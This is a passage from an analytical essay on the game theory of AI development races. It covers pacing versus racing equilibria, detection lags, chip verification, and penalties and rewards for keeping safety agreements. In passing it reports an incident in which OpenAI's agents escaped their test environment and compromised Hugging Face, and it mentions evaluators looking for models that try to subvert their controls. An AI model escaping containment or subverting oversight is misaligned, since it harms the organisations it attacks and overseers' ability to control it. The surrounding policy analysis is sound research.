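In the middle region, whether a slowdown pays depends on what the rival does next. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that is level with safety and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. They use a hazard that rises with distance, with an effective value of 0.9. If the leader slows to speed g, its racing rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff, per unit of its initial profit, is then:

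- 0.370 if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up;
- 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and the leader resumes racing too.

Racing from the start would have given it 0.345. Slowing down is a good decision against only one of the two rivals, but both behave the same way until they catch up.

The mistake is small, however. The leader loses only about 0.005 if its rival doesn't follow, because its lead was short and being safe from disaster while it slows down makes up for most of the loss. If the rival does follow, the leader gains about 0.025, so it should try slowing down if it thinks the chance of that is at least 17%.

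Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause, in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. He was replying to the writer Scott Alexander, who had argued against companies stopping alone. Irving concedes that the condition adds a difficulty, because the company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

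Anthropic's position in June 2026 was more cautious. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. A firm in the middle region should respond this way to a rival that slows down, but the policy doesn't settle which firm slows down first. Two companies with this policy could keep racing indefinitely even if both were sincerely willing to stop.

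Going first looks more promising in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where rivals follow a company that convincingly commits to a slower course. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the resulting race can leave every company better off. This result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's partly because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the commitment holds, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader can go back to racing at any time and its rival knows it.

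Only a leader can make the offer, because the hazard depends on the most capable firm. A firm behind a racing rival faces the same danger whether it races or not, so it would give up profit for nothing by slowing down. In *Strategic Preemption*, the cost of a disaster likewise doesn't affect the choice between deploying first and coming second, because a firm bears the same risk either way. Suppose AGI costs 10 to deploy, has an 80% chance of being safe, and is worth nothing to whoever comes second. Deploying first is better than coming second if AGI is worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5, however bad a disaster would be. But deployment is worth its expected cost only if AGI is worth more than 62.5 when a disaster costs 200, or more than 112.5 when it costs 400. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of values at which rivals deploy at an expected loss.

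The two papers seem to contradict each other because they describe different moments. In *Strategic Preemption*, the rival is about to deploy anyway, so waiting does not reduce the danger. Fear of disaster can restrain a firm only while it can still affect the danger, either directly, because it leads, or through its rival's response.

### The threat of a renewed race

Firms can also respond to each other's past conduct. Under grim trigger, they threaten to race permanently if any firm stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show in Proposition 3 that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing to every firm at every point along the way.

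The condition is necessary because any firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff by racing. It is sufficient because the threat to race is credible, since a firm's best reply to a racing rival is to race when the hazard is at most (1 − g)α. The result holds for many kinds of profit function, as long as a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate of at least α and its rival's capability does not raise that profit.

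Unlike in the yearly careful-or-fast game, the rival reacts instantly, so a firm that cheats gets no head start. The same paper shows that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a model. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also covers delayed observation, in a race where a firm that stops can never restart.

Joint pacing can last only if every firm prefers it to joint racing, and firms that differ may not all do so. Suppose that the hazard is 0.6 and that α is 2.5 for B instead of 2, perhaps because B is better at turning capability into sales. A gets 0.4 from joint pacing and 0.385 from joint racing, so it prefers to pace. B gets 0.444 from joint pacing and 0.476 from joint racing, so it prefers to race. A's threat to race therefore doesn't deter B, and no agreement to keep pacing can last.

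As in Barrett's treaties, both firms would usually gain by forgiving a departure, and Proposition 3 does not require the threat to hold despite that incentive. The simpler pacing equilibrium in Theorem 1 has less of this problem because the firms return to pacing once the one behind has caught up, provided they have not gone too far above safety.

Theorem 2 covers all equilibria, including any in which firms reward or punish past conduct. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and r + λ is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β), then in every equilibrium, firms that start level with each other and with safety race forever. Each firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff, and no other path gives them as high a combined payoff. In the worked example, r = 3 and λ is below 0.5, so the theorem does not apply because r + λ would have to exceed 5. Permanent pacing is still ruled out there, but more complicated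 arrangements may not be. The theorem would apply with a discount rate of 5.

The other half of Theorem 2 limits the danger when r is greater than α and g is greater than 1/2. It does not cover the worked example, where g is exactly 1/2. A firm that pauses is guaranteed a minimum payoff, because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. A path with too much risk would give the firms less than that minimum, so it cannot be an equilibrium. This puts a ceiling on the chance of disaster by any given date. The ceiling is loose because the calculation lets the firms put off their risks until just before that date and take none afterwards. Self-interest therefore limits the danger, but the limit may be far higher than anyone else would accept.

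### Faster safety work and more patient firms

According to Proposition 1, faster safety research makes restraint easier because it reduces what the firms give up by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.45, both firms would prefer a race when g is 0.5, but when g is 0.8, pacing would be an equilibrium and racing would not.

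Even very fast safety research may not stop firms from racing if the hazard rises gradually from zero as they move past the safety line. Racing firms then stay close to the line, where the danger is slight. If the hazard rises slowly enough, they will still race when safety advances at almost their own top speed.

Patience matters only if the hazard rises with distance. Racing firms then meet the worst danger late, and an impatient firm gives it little weight. With the rising hazard from the example of the leader that slows down, the effective hazard depends on the discount rate as follows:

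| Discount rate (r) | Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | Pacing only |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing or pacing |
| 5 | 0.62 | Racing or pacing |
| 8 | 0.41 | Racing only |

The physical danger is the same in every row. A company that is short of money, or whose managers expect to leave soon, could give that danger less than half the weight a patient company would.

### Late starts, costly safety and more rivals

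Most of these results assume that the firms begin level with each other and with safety. If they are already ahead of safety, they have to wait for it to catch up, losing growth while the danger continues. In the worked example with a hazard of 0.75, two tied firms will wait only if they are less than about 0.04 units ahead. Racing firms cover that distance in 0.085 units of time, or about ten months if a unit is ten years. After that they prefer to race forever, even though they would have chosen to pace if they had started in time. At a hazard of 1.5, they have a little over two years before this happens.

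Nobody knows where the safety line is for real AI systems, but some developers think they are close to it. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

The leader gives up little by slowing down if its lead is short, but with a longer lead it must wait longer for its rival and give up more.

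In the model, safety progress takes no effort from the firms, and they cannot change its speed, g. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, inspect them and hold them back, and rejects the comparison of AI development to a dice roll with fixed odds. If so, g depends partly on the firms, and they may spend too little on safety because it is a public good. If each leaves the research to the other and g drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the cutoffs rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.75. If the firms instead move staff from capabilities to safety while they slow down, as Irving suggests, and g rises to 0.8, racing is no longer an equilibrium at the same hazard. A slowdown therefore helps to sustain itself if it speeds up safety research, but not if it merely leaves researchers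 idle.

Amodei also refers to a sizable number of actors able to build powerful AI, whereas the model has two firms. A simple extension suggests that more rivals would widen the middle region. Suppose that α is 2, g is 1/2, and each additional rival lowers a firm's profit at a rate of 0.5. The lower cutoff is 0.75 with two firms, 0.5 with three and zero with five, because a joint race among five firms no longer raises anyone's profit. The upper cutoff remains at 1, since a firm that slows down alone gives up the same growth however many rivals it has. With more rivals, the firms have more to gain from pacing together, but racing remains an equilibrium, and each of five firms has to trust four others instead of one. A similar trap appears above the critical number of firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

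Assuming that only the leading firm's capability matters may make restraint look harder than it is. If every racing firm added its own danger, even a follower could make itself safer by slowing down.

### When developers disagree about the risk

Unlike real developers, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard and agree on it. In the careful-or-fast game, if developer A estimates p at 0.1 and developer B estimates it at 0.4, A sees a prisoner's dilemma and B sees a stag hunt. If they play only once, both race. B's assurances cannot change A's decision, but evidence about the risk might.

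If A and B play every year, they can sustain an agreement despite their disagreement. B needs no patience to keep it, and A needs a discount factor of at least 0.425. If they pooled their evidence and both settled on 0.25, B would no longer be in a stag hunt, because racing against a careful rival would now be worth 10.5 to it. This wouldn't help in a single round, but in repeated play it would lower the discount factor A needs to about 0.08. Sharing evidence would therefore make the agreement much more robust, even though it would reassure the more worried company.

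The same asymmetry appears in the model with speeds. If A believes the hazard is 0.4 and B believes it is 0.8, A prefers to race and B's best reply is to race too. If B instead believes the hazard is 1.2 and leads by 0.1, it will pace alone, but only for the 0.2 units of time that A takes to catch up. After that, B can no longer reduce the danger by holding back, because A determines it.

Developers can easily disagree about the value of p. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, while forecasts of other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control, are considerably higher. Two executives could accept all these forecasts and still use different values of p if they disagreed about which outcomes would ruin their company. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the risk of extinction should make coordinated restraint attractive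 even to the likely winner of a race, since the winner would die too. It concedes that the argument weakens if developers discount the risk or believe they can control advanced AI.

Accidents might bring rivals' estimates of the danger closer together. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that smaller disasters will not slow a race, because the prize stays just as large. But Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in August 2026, after its agents escaped their test environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. One partial pause by the company responsible is weak evidence that an accident would restrain its rivals.

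Some disagreements are harder to resolve with evidence because they concern the developers themselves. A company may believe that AI is very dangerous in its rival's hands but less so in its own, and the rival may believe the reverse. *Strategic Preemption* calls the resulting incentive to deploy first a saviour premium, equal to the cost of a disaster multiplied by the difference in safety. Suppose a disaster costs 200 and deployment costs 10. A player that thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70% gains an extra 20 from going first, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the players most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to race.

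In *Contra Scott on SURA* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026), the programmer Vitalik Buterin criticises a plan of this kind, which Alexander had wanted to keep open as an option. Under the plan, the companies most concerned with safety race ahead, pause together when their systems are about to become truly dangerous, and use their lead to make one of those systems safe. Buterin thinks Alexander's motives are far better than those of people who simply want their own side to win, but says the two plans are the same in practice. Rivals can observe only that a company is accelerating, not why, and in a stag hunt their best reply is to accelerate too.

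## How quickly must cheating be seen?

Developers may not find out for months that a rival is accelerating, although Buterin assumes they can tell. Until they find out, they cannot respond, and an agreement without outside enforcement depends on that response. If the monitoring lag, the time between a breach and its discovery, is long enough, the agreement fails however willing the other developers are to retaliate.

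The careful-or-fast game gives a rough idea of how long is too long. If the lag lasts k years, a cheat collects its extra income for k years before its rival starts racing too, and the condition for keeping the agreement becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For a company with a δ of 0.63, the agreement holds if rivals would notice cheating within about 11 months when racing carries no risk, 22 months when the risk, p, is 0.1, and 42 months when p is 0.2. Rivals must therefore notice sooner when racing is less dangerous. Models built on quite different assumptions show the same pattern.

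### When bad luck looks like cheating

That calculation assumes that the evidence is conclusive once it arrives. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model of cartels, the evidence is inconclusive because members cannot observe one another's output directly, so they sometimes have to start a price war even though nobody has cheated.

The same reasoning applies to the careful-or-fast game. Suppose A and B cannot see each other's choices, but each year they may see a warning sign, such as a rival model that is suspiciously good. When both are careful, the sign still appears by chance in 10% of years. Whenever it appears, both race for a fixed number of years and then return to being careful. If p is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, the shortest punishment that deters cheating depends on how reliably cheating produces the sign:

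| Chance of the sign in a year when one developer cheats | Shortest punishment that works | Share of years spent racing | Average yearly payoff (discounted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 9% | 9.71 |
| 50% | 3 years | 23% | 9.31 |
| 30% | 10 years | 50% | 8.70 |
| 25% | none is long enough | 100% | 6.48 |

In the first three rows, nobody cheats, so every punishment falls on two developers that have kept their word. Both know this, because neither had any reason to cheat. They must still carry out the punishment, because otherwise cheating would carry no penalty.

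When AI developers punish each other by racing, a false alarm endangers everyone, whereas a price war costs a cartel money but benefits its customers. At p = 0.1, three years of joint racing carry a 47% chance of at least one disaster. Better evidence would reduce this danger even if nobody cheated, because it would cause fewer false alarms. If the sign appeared by chance in 2% of years instead of 10%, and still appeared in half of the years with cheating, a two-year punishment would be enough to deter cheating, and the developers would spend less than 4% of their time racing instead of 23%.

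### How long can progress stay hidden?

AI developers finish their models some time before they release them, so rivals see one another's progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds this delay to its game-theoretic model of racing and pacing. Each AI model becomes public after a fixed lag L, so a firm sees only the capability its rival had L earlier. Until its release, an AI model earns nothing and poses no risk.

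Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race. After a time L, its first model to exceed the agreed pace comes out, and the rival starts racing in response. The rival's faster models take another L to come out, and until then the cheat's released models improve at full speed while the rival's improve at the agreed pace. This gives the cheat a permanent lead of (1 − g)L.

In Proposition 4, pacing can survive in the middle range of risk only if L is no greater than a critical value, L\*, at which cheating and pacing are worth the same. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, as in the earlier example, pacing is worth 0.4. If the hazard λ is constant above the safety line, cheating is worth

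B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)],

and setting this equal to 0.4 gives

L\* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ).

If a unit of time is again ten years, the limits are as follows:

| Hazard (λ) | Hazard per year | Longest lag (L\*) | In calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | pacing fails at any lag | – |
| 0.6 | 6% | 0.09 | 10.5 months |
| 0.75 | 7.5% | 0.27 | 2.7 years |
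| 0.9 | 9% | 0.61 | 6.1 years |
| 1.2 | 12% | pacing can survive any lag | – |

Cheating must be detected faster when the hazard is lower, because the punishment for cheating is a joint race, which is then only slightly worse than pacing. At a hazard of 0.6, a joint race is worth 0.385, only 4% less than pacing, so a small head start makes up for the difference. A firm that could race in secret for six months would end up with 0.394 and would not cheat, but with two years it would get 0.416 and would cheat. At a hazard of 0.9, a joint race is worth 14% less than pacing, so the head start would have to be much longer to make up for the difference.

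The limits in months and years depend on how fast the race runs. A ten-year unit means profits grow by 10% a year in a joint race, which is slow for AI. If everything happened five times as fast, the limit of 10.5 months would shrink to about two months, and the limit of 6.1 years to about 15 months. A detection lag short enough to sustain an agreement now may be too long once AI speeds up AI research.

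The game-theoretic model also assumes that an unreleased AI model is of no use to its developer. If it helps to build the next one, the secret lead grows faster than the formula allows, and the true L\* is lower. If unreleased models are also dangerous, the cheat bears more of the risk during its head start, which raises L\*. Joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, so quick detection makes pacing possible but does not ensure it.

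### When a firm that stops cannot restart

In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that cannot threaten to resume the race. Each advances at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both have stopped.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go past the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival's technology was frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

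A firm that stops first takes a risk if its rival is slow to learn of the stop. Its technology stands still while the rival keeps improving, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If the delay is too long, neither firm is willing to stop first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until a disaster happens.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 1 per unit of time, a discount rate of 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. For each unit of current profit, a firm's payoff is 10 if both firms stop now, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never finds out. Racing forever is an equilibrium if news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach its rival.

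That limit is very easy to meet, because a race in this example lasts only one unit on average before disaster. With a delay of 15 units, the news that a firm has stopped first has about a 6% chance of reaching its rival in time. Stopping first still breaks even at that delay, but only because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. If the hazard were 0.6, the limit would fall to seven units, so here too a smaller danger requires faster news.

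When news travels faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping. Each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so both may continue past the ceiling. But holding out gains a firm only the progress it makes before it learns that its rival has stopped, and faster news reduces that gain. Once monitoring is fast, Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

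### What can developers observe?

Rivals can test a model on the day it is released, but they learn only how far its developer had got some time earlier. Until recently, outside evaluators often learned little sooner, because they tested the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Tests just before release could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development.

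Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, so they can follow work in progress. Amodei calls them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. If the evaluators reported internal progress to the other developers, the monitoring lag would depend on how often they reported rather than on release dates.

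GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear rules for escalating urgent findings. With quarterly reports alone, a breach could go unreported for about three months. In the pacing example, that is within the 10.5-month limit of the slower version but over the two-month limit of the faster one.

The evaluators would also have to measure what the agreement limits. GovAI wants them to start with how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models are aligned. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Neither programme focuses on how fast capabilities are advancing. An evaluator could find every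 model well aligned and still not know whether the company was keeping to an agreed pace.

Access also differs between companies. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given employee-level access to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of that. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

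Records of chip use provide another kind of evidence. Developers train frontier models on very large numbers of chips, so these records show how much effort is going into the next model. Under one AI Futures Project plan for a pause between the United States and China, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training runs would take place in audited clusters. Companies could adopt a smaller version by opening their training records to a common auditor.

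Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, propose building verification into the chips. Each AI chip would carry a secure second processor that could prove statements about what the chip had done or would do. An international body would agree on the design, oversee production, and keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. They think a basic version could expand fairly quickly but very high assurance would take longer, partly because existing commercial security designs are often not good enough for rival states to rely on.

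Such chips could support two types of agreement. Under a verification agreement, the chips report what they have run, and members can still break the terms and face the response. Under what Aarne and Petrie call a ruleset agreement, the chips block any computation the agreement forbids, so the hardware enforces the terms and members no longer have to rely on one another's self-interest.

Both types of agreement could break down badly. Members of a verification agreement keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, and could use all of it in a dangerous race as soon as the agreement collapsed. Under a ruleset agreement, if the restrictions failed for only one side, that side could build a large lead while its rival was still bound. Under either type, developers who find more efficient methods could build more capable systems within the same limit on computing power, so the parties would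 have to keep revising the limit.

### What odds would tempt a cheat?

Aarne and Petrie also estimate how good detection has to be, in a model of two states or blocs. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and count both losing a race and suffering a catastrophe as 0. Let U be the value of winning, D the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and W the chance that whoever defects first wins the race if there is no catastrophe. Keeping the agreement pays as long as

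U × (1 − D) × W < 1.

The speed of detection affects W, the defector's chance of winning. If the other side notices at once, W stays close to 50%, and it rises with the length of the head start. Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a reasonable upper value for U and 10% as a reasonable lower value for D. With those values, defection is worthwhile only for a state with at least a 74% chance of winning, or odds of about three to one. They think chip-based verification could plausibly work fast enough to make such odds very unlikely.

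The result is very sensitive to the value of winning:

| Value of winning (U) | Odds needed if D is 10% | Odds needed if D is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93% | defection never pays |
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 5 | 22% | 29% |
| 10 | 11% | 14% |

When D is 10% and U is above about 2.2, defection is worthwhile even at 50%, so instant detection would not deter it. Aarne and Petrie's figure of 1.5 for U assumes that states care much less about gaining territory and resources than about keeping what they have. If states valued gains in proportion to their size, U would be between 2 and 10.

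Companies may be closer to that second case. If two careful developers share a market equally and a winner would take all of it, U is 2, and it is higher if the decisive system also enlarges the market. However, a company whose owners and staff would suffer in a catastrophe might give D more weight. The model treats losing the race as equal to catastrophe, but a company that loses can usually still sell something. Racing is therefore less risky than the model assumes, and cooperation is somewhat less stable.

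If the risk is high enough, defecting is never worthwhile, even for a state that is sure of winning. Aarne and Petrie write this condition as D > 1/U, but their own inequality implies D > 1 − 1/U. When U is 1.5, the threshold is therefore 33%, not 67%, which strengthens their case.

### Why does a pause become harder to verify?

Parties that can verify an agreement at the start may not be able to later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a pause between two states, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The later the follower starts a secret programme, the more chips it can use.

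In the main example, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it began cheating a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. By then the leader would have less than half as long to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between them had not changed.

Gan then asks how much monitoring each state would pay for. A state gets 2.5 from cooperation before monitoring costs, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1 from an open race. A state that cheats and is caught in time also gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection in time reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. If the other side has 12 months to respond, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find a breach is enough.

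As the response time shrinks, the same 32% requires more intensive monitoring. Neither state will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. They reach that limit when the response time is down to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Changes to the example move this date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
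| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart after detection | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never holds |

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction is more reliable because it follows from the growth in computing power. An agreement that also limited the computing power developers could use for research would presumably last longer.

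The last row of the table is the most worrying for companies because several frontier developers are close to one another. If two rivals are exactly level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, and if any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. In Gan's main example, equal rivals can begin an agreement only if a lead must be at least 6.9 months to be decisive.

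Detecting cheating also doesn't help if the leader would rather not respond. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the scenario behind the model, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. Six months of safety research reduce the danger of a race enough to make the leader's threat to respond credible. The agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after which the shrinking response time is too short to sustain it.

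### Does transparency help rivals race?

Shortening the monitoring lag also gives developers more information about their rivals' progress. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this knowledge can make a race more dangerous, especially when the rivals are close and a small lead is decisive. Gan cites a related argument by Coe and Vaynman (2020) that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan's model accounts only for the resources that monitoring uses, so if transparency also made a state less secure, the agreement would end sooner than the table shows.

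Evaluators could avoid some of this conflict by reporting only whether each developer has kept within the agreed limit. But they would still have to measure the capabilities of unreleased models, so each developer would have to trust them with some of its most valuable secrets.

Fudenberg and Koh find a problem that a yes-or-no report doesn't remove. When each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops racing, two willing firms can still cooperate if both stop at an agreed time, or if one stops first and the other follows when it hears the news. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, but it also gives a firm more reason to race a little past the agreed time, until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped.

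In one example, a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Stopping together is an equilibrium if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile and cooperation is possible again.

Faster news does this kind of harm only at certain levels of trust. In the example, those levels run from about 7% to 12%, which means the firms barely trust each other. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas give a range of about 34% to 42%, which is more plausible for real competitors. Developers with trust in that range could be worse off with moderately fast reports than with slow ones, and would need reports fast enough to make it safe to go first.

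## Who can punish a developer that breaks its word?

Fast detection deters cheating only if someone then punishes the cheater. The other developers can do this by returning to the race or by imposing a penalty that affects only the cheater. Otherwise, they need an outside body with its own power to punish.

### Why would anyone carry out a threat to race?

Punishing a breach by returning to the race also hurts the developers that punish, so all of them would gain from agreeing to cooperate again. Game theorists call this renegotiation, and a developer that expects it has little reason to fear grim trigger.

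In the careful-or-fast game at p = 0.1, A and B can get round this by making the punishment profitable for the victim. Suppose that after a breach A must be careful for a year while B races, and that both are then careful again. B earns 12.6 in that year, more than the 10 it would get by forgiving, so it has no reason to renegotiate. A earns only 3.6. It could refuse and race for 6.48, but it would still have the year of penance ahead of it. Accepting is better if

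3.6(1 − δ) + 10δ ≥ 6.48,

which means a δ of at least 0.45, barely above the 0.425 that grim trigger requires.

However, B's year of racing carries a 10% chance of disaster. If a disaster ends the game for good, a patient B may not want to take that chance. Let A have a δ of 0.6 and B a δ of 0.9:

| | Value to A (δ = 0.6) | Value to B (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| A never cheats | 25.0 | – |
| A cheats once and B forgives | 26.1 | 100 after the breach |
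| A cheats once and does a year's penance | 21.8 | 93.6 after the breach |

Penance would deter A, but B prefers to forgive, and if A foresees this, it will cheat. The developer that cares most about avoiding a disaster is therefore the easiest to exploit. But A can't cheat every year, because B would race too if it expected A never to stop, so A has to persuade B that each breach is the last.

As in Barrett's treaties, punishers in larger groups may prefer to forgive even when punishing carries no risk of disaster.

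### Who pays for a penalty?

A penalty aimed only at the cheat would spare everyone else. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples: reporting a rival's misconduct to the authorities or the press, and refusing to work with that rival. But the punisher may lose a useful partner or face a lawsuit, while every developer benefits if the cheat reforms. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and a developer that keeps the agreement but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider.

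Suppose six developers each gain one third of a unit from every unit of effort that any of them puts into safety. One has stopped contributing, and a penalty would make it contribute one unit over another year but lower the punisher's own payoff by 0.5. The other five would gain 1.67 in total, but the punisher's share would be only 0.33, leaving it 0.17 worse off than if it had not punished.

If the penalty worked for three years, each of the five would gain 1 from it, so any of them would punish if it were sure that nobody else would. But each would prefer that another did it. If they cannot coordinate, in one equilibrium each punishes with a probability of 16%, which leaves a 42% chance that nobody does. With only two potential punishers, the chance that neither punishes would be 25%.

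The developers could take turns punishing, but someone would then have to punish a developer that skipped its turn. People in laboratory games often pay to punish free riders anyway, though a company's shareholders may be less willing to pay.

### Penalties for those who sign

Han and several colleagues have added penalties to their model of a race for a prize that can be won soon. In the model, a safe developer moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one moves at speed v but has a chance r of losing everything. When v is 1.5, safe behavior leaves both developers better off if r is above 33%, but it spreads only if r is above 78%.

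In the 2020 model, a safe developer can slow an unsafe rival from the next round onwards, but this also slows the safe developer. If the penalty cuts the rival's speed by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3, the rival moves at 0.5 and the punisher at 0.7, so the punisher wins the prize. Punishers take over at every level of risk, including levels below 33%, where two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

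The obvious remedy is to penalise speed only when it is dangerous enough, but nobody may know r until the technology is in wide use. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a way round this. Before a race, two developers can agree to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and only a signatory that breaks it faces a penalty. Developers can follow any of five strategies:

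- **Punishing signatory:** signs, is safe with another signatory, and penalises a partner that cheats. It races against anyone that won't sign.
- **Non-punishing signatory:** does the same but never penalises anyone. This is the second-order free rider.
- **Cheat:** signs and then races.
- **Open racer:** refuses to sign and races.
- **Safe outsider:** refuses to sign but is always safe.

A punishing signatory that meets an open racer races too, so each has the same chance of the prize. What separates the two strategies is how they do against their own kind. Two signatories share the prize safely, which is worth 1/2 to each, and two open racers get it sooner but may lose it, which is worth (1 − r)v/2. If the small cost of signing is left out, signing therefore spreads when

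1/2 > (1 − r)v/2, or r > 1 − 1/v.

This is exactly the level of risk above which both developers gain from safety. Nobody has to estimate it, because below that level developers that race openly do better than the signatories and displace them.

Cheats are harder to deal with, and here the cost of the penalty matters. The same formulas give these thresholds when v is 1.5 and a penalty takes 1 from a racer's speed:

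| Who faces a penalty | Safety spreads above this risk if punishing costs 0.3 in speed | If punishing costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 78% | 78% |
| Every unsafe developer | any risk | 60% |
| Only signatories that cheat | 33% | 33% against open racers, 60% against cheats |

When penalties are a small burden to impose, voluntary agreements lead to the right amount of racing at every level of risk, while having no rule allows too much and a blanket penalty allows too little. When penalties are a heavy burden to impose, cheats can displace honest signatories if the risk is between 33% and 60%. But a population of cheats earns no more than a population of open racers, and honest signatories can displace open racers. In Han and colleagues' simulations of 100 developers, agreements led to less unsafe conduct than blanket penalties did at a risk of 60%, for most sizes of penalty.

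As long as nobody cheats, free riders (signatories that would never punish a cheat) earn as much as signatories that would. Free riders can therefore gradually replace punishers, which makes the signatories easy for cheats to exploit. An institution that imposes the penalties removes this problem because developers no longer bear the burden of punishing, and Han and colleagues found similar results in that version of the model.

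Companies enter these agreements voluntarily, but someone enforces them afterwards. Han and colleagues describe the agreements as binding and suggest legal contracts as a way to ensure compliance. Their result supports letting companies choose whether to sign, but it gives no reason to expect companies to honour a promise that carries no penalty. They also assume that a breach is discovered immediately and that a penalty can slow down the company that commits it.

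Two further assumptions matter for AI. First, "over-regulation" counts only the developers' payoffs, so a blanket penalty that is excessive by that measure could still be right for the public. Second, each race has only two developers. If five signatories faced one developer that raced openly, they would have to abandon safety among themselves to stop it from winning, which brings back the threat of a general race.

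### Would rewards work better?

In the 2020 paper's model, safe developers can also reward one another, for example by exchanging knowledge or staff. If a reward adds 1 to a safe partner's speed and slows the giver by 0.3, two developers that reward each other move at 1.7, faster than two unsafe ones. Safety is then better for both at any level of risk, and there is no over-regulation. According to Han and colleagues, rewards can speed up development in several scenarios while keeping it safe.

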